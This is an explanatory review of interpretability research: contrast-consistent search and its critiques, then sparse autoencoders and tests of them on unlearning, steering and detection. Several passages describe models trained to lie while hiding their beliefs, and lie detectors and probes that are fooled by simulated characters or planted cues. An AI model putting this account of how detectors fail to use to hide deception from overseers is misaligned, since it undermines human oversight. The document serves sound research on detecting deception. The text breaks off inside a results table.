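If the word "Yes" shifts every activation by the same amount, this step removes the shift. The probe is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

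$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes it unless at least one output is close to 0. For the question about cats, four possible pairs of outputs give these losses:

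| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The final answer is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. This is 0.85 in the first row, meaning that cats are mammals, and 0.15 in the last row, meaning that they are not. Both rows have the same loss, so the loss cannot be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers in the test set and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50%.

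### Accuracy in the original experiments

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested contrast-consistent search on six models of several designs, including T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained for question answering. The ten datasets covered sentiment, topic classification of news and encyclopedia text, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The averages exclude T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

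The baseline was each model's zero-shot answer, the one it rates as more likely without having seen worked examples, adjusted so that both answers come up equally often. Over the five remaining models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the baseline 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels 83.7%. CCS beat the baseline by 12.7 points on T5 but was 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa, and without T5 its average gain would have been about 1.9 points instead of four. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the baseline.

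Two further results bear more directly on truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, so what it detected was not specific to reviews. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to test whether CCS would still work when the model's outputs were wrong. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In a footnote, they report that correctly answered questions had much the same effect. This weakens the evidence, because the prefix may have lowered accuracy by being unfamiliar rather than by being false.

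### What the paper claimed, and what readers took from it

Burns and colleagues called their results an initial step towards discovering what models know, as distinct from what they say. They argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", so a direction with those properties probably tracks truth. They described their investigation of what contrast-consistent search (CCS) had found as preliminary. They thought such techniques might one day detect when a model is lying, but said they had not tested this.

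Some readers thought contrast-consistent search had shown more than it had. In a March 2023 blog post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) wrote that people often "got a bit carried away", and he thought the presentation had contributed. For example, an illustration with a single probe could suggest that one probe had worked on every task, but the main experiments trained a separate probe for each dataset.

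The first warnings came in the same month as the paper. Burns, its first author, wrote in a companion post that Roger quotes that CCS might find a different "truth-like" feature instead of a model's beliefs. He expected a model to have only a few such features, so that a little extra information would identify the right one. Huben disagreed that December. He suspected that there could be many, because language models can play many roles, according to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023).

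### Random probes and twenty directions

Roger tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets for which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%. One result in favour of CCS was that a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes, which makes it unlikely that CCS picks up a different quirk in each dataset.

But Roger also tried probes with random, untrained weights, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. They scored this high partly because the scoring rule reverses all of a probe's answers when it does worse than chance. CCS did better than these random probes, but comparing it with 50% had made it look more impressive than it was. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that later work should use random probes as the baseline, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

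Roger next trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to tell which represents the model's beliefs. The CCS paper's author replied that the paper had never claimed a unique direction, and that the 20 directions might all sort statements the same way.

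The reply is persuasive on this point. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers alone separates true from false perfectly, and the three directions are at right angles, but they all capture the same distinction. Roger himself gave a similar example in the discussion. He had also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. His experiment shows that CCS misses some available information, but not that a model has 20 competing representations of truth.

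He also compared the CCS loss with that of a probe that ignores the input and always outputs 0.4, which is $0.4^2 + (0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.20$. On test questions, CCS sometimes had a higher loss than this because it assigned high probability to both "Yes" and "No", or low probability to both. Its answers could still be right on average, but in those cases its outputs did not behave like probabilities. In GPT-J's last layer, adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate but did not affect a probe trained with labels. CCS worked better with such endings eight layers earlier.

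### Contrast pairs without the special loss

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that most of the method's success came from the contrast pairs, not the new loss. The evidence was already in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues had also applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$. PCA, which finds the direction along which data vary most, got an average accuracy of 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. Burns and colleagues had presented this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. Emmons's reading is less favourable to their argument, because it implies that the consistency loss contributed little to the method's success.

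A short calculation shows why the two methods behave alike. Let $u$ and $v$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Both average zero after normalization, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = \mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore selects for roughly the same properties as CCS, although nobody designed it around the logic of truth. Any strong property that separates the two texts of a pair in opposite directions would meet these criteria.

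In July, Levinstein and Herrmann criticized CCS. According to Farquhar and colleagues, they found that it sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth. Someone who believes that the earth is flat, for example, also denies that it is not flat, so this belief passes the negation test just as an astronomer's does.

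### A proof about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned this objection into a theorem in December 2023. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1 - h\}^2$, which is also 0 because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the final answer to every question is $h(q)$.

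Suppose $h$ is 1 when a question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are frogs reptiles?" has 16, so the probe outputs yes for both. Its outputs are perfectly consistent and confident in both cases, but the one about frogs is wrong.

Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. For any CCS probe and any rule $g$, subtracting both outputs from 1 wherever the probe's answer differs from $g$ produces a probe that follows $g$ and has the same loss. This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Changing (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8) would lower the original term from 0.04 to 0.01. The corrected term squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.01 in both cases.

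The theorems do not show that CCS will learn such a rule. A linear probe can follow the number of letters only if the activations represent it in a suitable form, and they probably do not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. These conditions could lead CCS to the probe that tracks knowledge, but the loss alone gives no reason to expect this.

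### Banana, Shed and Alice

To test whether this happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used two versions of T5, one of them trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points, alongside PCA and k-means clustering.

The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. In Chinchilla, the methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes separated the texts by the added word instead, with 100% accuracy. Other cases were less clear. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla, and the instruction-trained T5 was more resistant to the added words.

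A more realistic test added a character's opinion, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". In Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. The instruction-trained T5 showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

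It is less certain whether CCS had found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. The prompt also describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and it ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A speaker who copies Alice would truthfully give her opinion, so it is debatable which answer a perfect truth detector should give. The banana experiment does not have this problem.

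In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it did not state her opinion about the example in question. The CCS probes in Chinchilla differed only in their random starting points, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and the instruction-trained T5 remained accurate with all the methods.

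Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs. Selecting by loss might discard some failures, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the selected probe to be the one that tracks truth.

The last kind of test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with nothing planted. Instructing Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid myths improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Without labels, a researcher would have had no principled way to choose between the prompts.

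### The length of the delay

If Roger's post counts as the first direct test, the lag was three months, partly because he could adapt the original code. His post narrowed the common reading of the paper, but one of the paper's authors denied having claimed that the direction was unique. If the paper never made that claim, the first contradiction came after seven months, with Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. The proof and the experiments with planted opinions came after 12 months.

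The theorem refutes the explanation that CCS works because the consistency of truth is enough to identify it, but it does not affect the measured accuracies. The claim that CCS finds what a model knows holds only if truth is the most prominent difference between the texts of a pair, which a researcher cannot easily check without labels.

### Repairs and later uses

Several repairs deal with narrower faults. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Burns and colleagues had already suggested conjunctions as a way to tell which end of a direction means "true". Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the loss and found tentative evidence of higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues mention that outputs with the new loss clustered around 0.5,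 which is another reason not to read them as probabilities.

The original experiments also used labels in a less visible way. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that CCS can fail when the training questions are not balanced. This matters because CCS is intended for questions that people cannot answer and therefore cannot balance.

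Cluster normalization more directly targets irrelevant differences between texts, such as whether they end in "Banana" or "Shed". It sorts the activations into groups and normalizes each group separately. If the texts ending in each word fall into separate groups, this removes the average difference between them before the search begins. The method is less likely to help with a character's beliefs, which may vary from question to question in the same way as truth does. In a talk on *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one of the paper's co-authors asked whether researchers could instead look inside the model for structural differences between features such as truth and a character's beliefs.

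*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, published in 2023 in the same month as the theorem, offered a partial defence. It reports that probes, including unsupervised ones, carried over from easy questions to hard ones and from contexts where a model answers truthfully to contexts where it does not. A method can therefore work in particular settings even if its loss does not guarantee that it will.

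*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset, and recasts it as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution. The result therefore no longer depends on the starting point, which had determined whether a probe followed Alice, but the new method does not by itself settle which property should count as truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on the original CCS loss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes CCS as less supervised than ordinary probing, but notes that it still needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

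CCS is still used as a baseline. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, includes CCS among its detectors and uses training labels only to decide which end of the CCS scale indicates false output.

### Elicitation and lie detection since 2025

Burns later worked on a different unsupervised method with Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, who describe their aim as eliciting skills from pretrained models. This is a more modest goal than finding beliefs, and it is easier to score. Their full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), compares the new method with CCS on three tasks:

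| Task | CCS | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Judging which responses are more helpful (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two readings, so the comparison favored CCS. The new method was also competitive with training on human labels on these tasks. But good accuracy on standard benchmarks does not resolve the 2023 objection, since CCS had also classified film reviews well until researchers added the word "banana" to the text.

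Burns and colleagues left lie detection for future work. Testing it requires a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. He tested four detectors: two activation probes, a detector based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning. On models that were only prompted to lie, all four did better as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, all except the judge became much less accurate. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which Cooney attributes partly to having selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

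Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that future unsupervised methods would still confuse a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates. In September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues) reported a closely related problem in eight lie-detection probes from earlier work. The researchers collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods reliably, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. The researchers call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other properties, so labels alone are unlikely to solve the problem seen with Alice.

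## Sparse autoencoders from 2022 to 2024, the method and the claims made for it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into thousands or millions of directions, whereas contrast-consistent search looks for a single direction that stands for truth. Researchers work out what each SAE direction means only after training, from the texts on which it is active. Between December 2022 and July 2024, they took the method from artificial data to a commercial language model. Their papers make three distinct claims: people can understand the directions that an SAE finds, the model uses these directions, and the directions will be useful for practical work such as detecting deception. The claims later fared differently, so it matters what evidence the early papers had for each.

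### More features than neurons

Many neurons in a network respond to several properties of the input, though researchers once hoped that each would respond to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron become active cannot tell which of the four the model is reading.

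Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed an explanation in 2022, called the superposition hypothesis. A model may represent more properties, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activations. With more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere. The interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

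Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: Korean text along (0.6, 0.8), citations along (0.8, −0.6) and HTTP requests along (−0.6, −0.8). The first neuron becomes more active for both Korean text and citations, so it seems to have two unrelated meanings. Korean text and HTTP requests point in opposite directions, so they would cancel out in a text with equal amounts of both. If such texts are very rare, the model loses little.

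### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. It has one hidden layer of units, the latents, and there are usually more of them than the activation has dimensions. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder uses the active latents to rebuild the activation:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

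Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction of length 1 that this latent contributes. Training chooses the weights, biases and directions that minimize the average of

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents and so keeps most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

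In the two-neuron layer, a Korean text that contains a citation might produce the activation (2, 1). Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions, uses them in both its encoder and decoder, and has no biases. The Korean latent has a strength of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the citation latent has 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. The HTTP latent would be −2, but the encoder turns it into 0. The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1 × (0.8, −0.6), which recovers (2, 1). The SAE has split two ambiguous numbers into two latents with clear meanings. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Leaving out the citation latent would reduce the penalty by 0.1 but add an error of 1.

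However, slightly lower strengths give a smaller loss than the correct answer. Strengths of 1.95 and 0.95 give an error of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.29, for a total of 0.295. An SAE of this kind therefore tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

### From artificial data to a commercial model

The sequence began in December 2022 with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then trained SAEs on them. To their slight surprise, the SAEs recovered the directions almost completely, which they could check against the directions they had used to make the data.

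Conjecture's results on a real but small language model, with six layers, were inconclusive. The team reasoned that SAEs of different sizes should agree if they were finding the model's features, since there is only one correct set of features and many incorrect ones. However, the directions the SAEs found often differed a great deal. The team listed several possible reasons, including too little training, SAEs that were too small, and a lack of consistent features in real models. They also warned that extracting features this way from the largest models might cost more than training them.

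In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) reported readable latents in two language models. Interim posts on this work had appeared over the summer, so the claim could be dated about two months earlier. Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a much more detailed study of a one-layer model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4 in mid-2024. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* made a large collection of SAEs freely available.

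| Date | Source | Model | Latents | How people judged the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Artificial data and a six-layer language model | Many sizes | Match with known directions, in the artificial data only |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Half to eight times the dimensions of the activation | GPT-4's descriptions, tested by prediction |
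| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | A person's scores, and Claude's descriptions tested by prediction |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Claude 3 Opus's ratings and predictions |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Over 30 million in more than 400 SAEs | Sample texts for each latent |

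Some of the larger latent counts overstate what the SAEs found. In the biggest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Google DeepMind noted that many of its 30 million latents probably overlap.

### Whether people can read the latents

Cunningham and colleagues measured the readability of latents with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent based on short texts that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on other texts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed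 by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning the description did not help predict its activations.

On average, the latents scored well above random directions, single dimensions of the activation, and directions found by two older statistical methods, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model, the latents scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might be partly responsible, because late latents are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, and GPT-4 was not given that information.

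Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading, since many neurons with several meanings seem to have just one at the top of their activation range. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's range into intervals. One member of the team scored the interpretability of 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered intervals scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant the scorer could not even guess at a meaning. The team also had Claude use its own descriptions of the units to predict which output tokens each one made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

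One latent in the same study responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The latter share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked this latent because Arabic script is easy to define.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen latents from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 neurons, and the latents were again easier for Claude 3 Opus to describe and predict. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Strong activity almost always meant that the bridge was mentioned. It was harder to measure how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present, which anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception needs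 to know, and the team left this to later work.

The evidence that latents are readable was good by the field's standards, with random samples and a blinded scorer. But much of it showed only that latents are easier to read than neurons, which is an easy standard to meet. Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) makes only this comparison, claiming "better units of analysis than individual neurons". In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called automated scoring useful but warned that it might introduce systematic biases.

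### Error, sparsity and other measures of progress

Scoring latents is slow and costly, so researchers mostly guided their work with numbers that a computer can calculate during training. One is the average number of active latents, known as L0. Another is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces, which was at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet with fewer than 300 latents active per token. A third, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

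$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If removing a layer's activations raises the model's prediction loss from 3.0 to 4.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 3.21, the loss recovered is 79%. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the SAE they studied most, which had 4,096 latents. They advised taking the figure "with a significant grain of salt", because closing the remaining gap might require very many rare latents. Cunningham and colleagues reported a less favorable result, in which replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, from 25 to 40.

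With these numbers, SAE researchers could treat a lower error as progress, as is common in the rest of machine learning. Templeton and colleagues chose the size and training time of their SAEs based on how the training loss fell as they used more computing power. They had found SAEs with a low loss tended to have readable latents, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one. Google DeepMind likewise cited lower error when it introduced the new SAE design in Gemma Scope.

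A better trade-off between error and sparsity means a more compact and accurate description of the activations, but there had been signs from the start that this was not enough to judge an SAE's quality. In Conjecture's tests on artificial data, SAEs with too weak a sparsity penalty had low reconstruction errors but recovered the known directions badly. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of quality and found nothing satisfactory. Google DeepMind's April 2024 update reports that SAEs trained to be less sparse, using more latents at once, learned better directions, even when the team then reconstructed activations from only a few of them.

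### Whether the latents are the model's own units

Most of these papers call the latents "features", the same word they use for the properties a model represents. The shared name suggests that the latents correspond to those properties, but the researchers were more careful about this in the text. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no position. Google DeepMind wrote only that researchers hope an SAE will find the features that the model actually uses.

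Bricken and colleagues had some evidence for this. An SAE learns only from activations and has no information about how the rest of the model uses them. But when they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, as expected from the latent's description. They also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

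They also ran a randomization test, shuffling the entries of each of the model's weight matrices. The SAE for the shuffled model mostly had latents for single tokens, and the team could not interpret the more complicated ones. They concluded that training gives activations a structure that does not come from the text alone. In January 2025, however, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported broadly similar quality measures for random and trained models.

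Some of the team's other observations were harder to reconcile with the idea that a model has one fixed set of units. Its SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One large SAE had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggested that smaller SAEs give a coarser summary of the model's true features, in which case finding their exact number matters less.

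The sparsity penalty could also produce such latents by itself. In the two-neuron example, a single latent pointing along (2, 1) would reconstruct the activation with a strength of 2.24, lowering the loss from 0.30 to 0.22. If the SAE has a spare latent and Korean citations are common, training may add a latent for them even though the model represents the two properties separately. Bricken and colleagues considered this explanation for the many versions of "the", but thought the model probably did represent some of the combinations itself.

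Cunningham and colleagues found that error and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting was clearly right. They took this as some evidence that an activation has no single correct decomposition, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments. Sharkey, who had helped introduce the method and had supervised their project, went further in a review written after October 2023. He thought that SAEs "probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features" and that their latents were probably too fine-grained, though he still expected SAEs to be central to the field.

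Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on steering, which means fixing a latent at an artificial strength and observing the output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for code errors made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and lowering it made the model predict a faulty program's output as if the fault were not there. The team called such results "compelling evidence" that its interpretations match how the model uses the latents. That seems too strong for the bridge result, because ten times the normal maximum is far from normal use, and the dispute over causal tracing had shown that an intervention can change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Removing a latent that is already active, as in the Arabic experiment, is a fairer test.

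The abstract of the paper's 2026 version acknowledges the difficulty directly: "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations."

### Early demonstrations of use

In this period, researchers mainly hoped that sparse autoencoders would prove useful. Cunningham and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour, which they called an ambitious dream. Google DeepMind hoped that Gemma Scope would help address false statements, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and deception. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

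Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful early comparison, testing SAE latents against directions found by PCA. They gave Pythia-410M a name-completion task like the John and Mary task others used with GPT-2, and patched in only selected latents from a run in which a different name was correct. Latents achieved a given change with fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions, and an SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The test used 50 examples of one well-studied behaviour, so it shows that latents can localize a behaviour more narrowly than PCA, but not that changing the behaviour requires an SAE.

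Steering had a weaker record. The examples from Claude 3 Sonnet compare steered output with the model's ordinary output, which shows that steering has an effect but not that it works better than another way of getting the same behaviour. In April 2024, Google DeepMind compared steering directions built from SAE latents with directions that Turner and colleagues had found without SAEs. The SAE directions worked better in some cases, but in others the team struggled to match the originals. None of these demonstrations compared an SAE with a simpler method on a task such as flagging harmful requests.

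## Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, 2024 to 2026

Early demonstrations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not settle whether they outperform simpler methods on practical tasks. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four studies compared the two on removing knowledge from a model, steering it, detecting concepts in text and flagging harmful requests. The simpler methods mostly did better. Supporters of SAEs have since argued that these were the wrong tasks to test, and that SAEs are better suited to finding things nobody knew to look for.

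### Making a model forget

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Google models. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model could get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the older model.

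Researchers looked for latents that were often active on hazardous text and rarely active on encyclopedia articles. Whenever one of these latents was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. One latent responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, and its normal maximum was about 11. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting this latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer more than 99% probability. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer equally high probability. The edit worked only when it pushed the latent far outside its normal range, which suggests that the model did not need this latent to answer correctly.

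The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of a model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. In the newer model, both methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and American history more than RMU did, although it seemed to harm the model's predictions of ordinary web text less. RMU was not a strong baseline, since the older model chose option A on 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before.

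Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They used the chosen latents only to recognize the topic, then pushed the activations along the directions of other, random latents. This worked much worse in the newer model but just as well in the older one. In the older model, the SAE may therefore have done little more than detect biology and trigger a disruption. They concluded that either SAEs or the methods for intervening with them would have to improve before the technique could compete with retraining. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, a follow-up from March 2025, defends a conditional version of the technique.

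This first test came 13 months after Cunningham and colleagues published their hopes for SAEs in September 2023, if the claim that SAEs would be useful dates from then. That claim was a hope rather than a finding, and failure on one task could only narrow it.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

The next comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), was much larger. It tested SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two in the 9-billion-parameter one. The concepts came from existing descriptions of the SAEs' latents, so each concept already had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

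GPT-4o mini wrote texts expressing each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary replies served as examples without it. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some of the test texts were traps that used a related word in a different sense.

One of the simplest baselines, difference in means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it:

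$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from the two kinds of training text. The method detects the concept in an activation $h$ by computing $h \cdot w$, and steers the model towards the concept by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. An SAE uses a single latent for both tasks, with the latent's encoder direction for detection and its decoder direction for steering.

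The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the user's instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

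$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply that fully includes the Golden Gate Bridge, only partly answers the question and is fluent might get ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.5. If it ignored the question, it would score 0. The average scores over all four layers were as follows.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives a language model instructions in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
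| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
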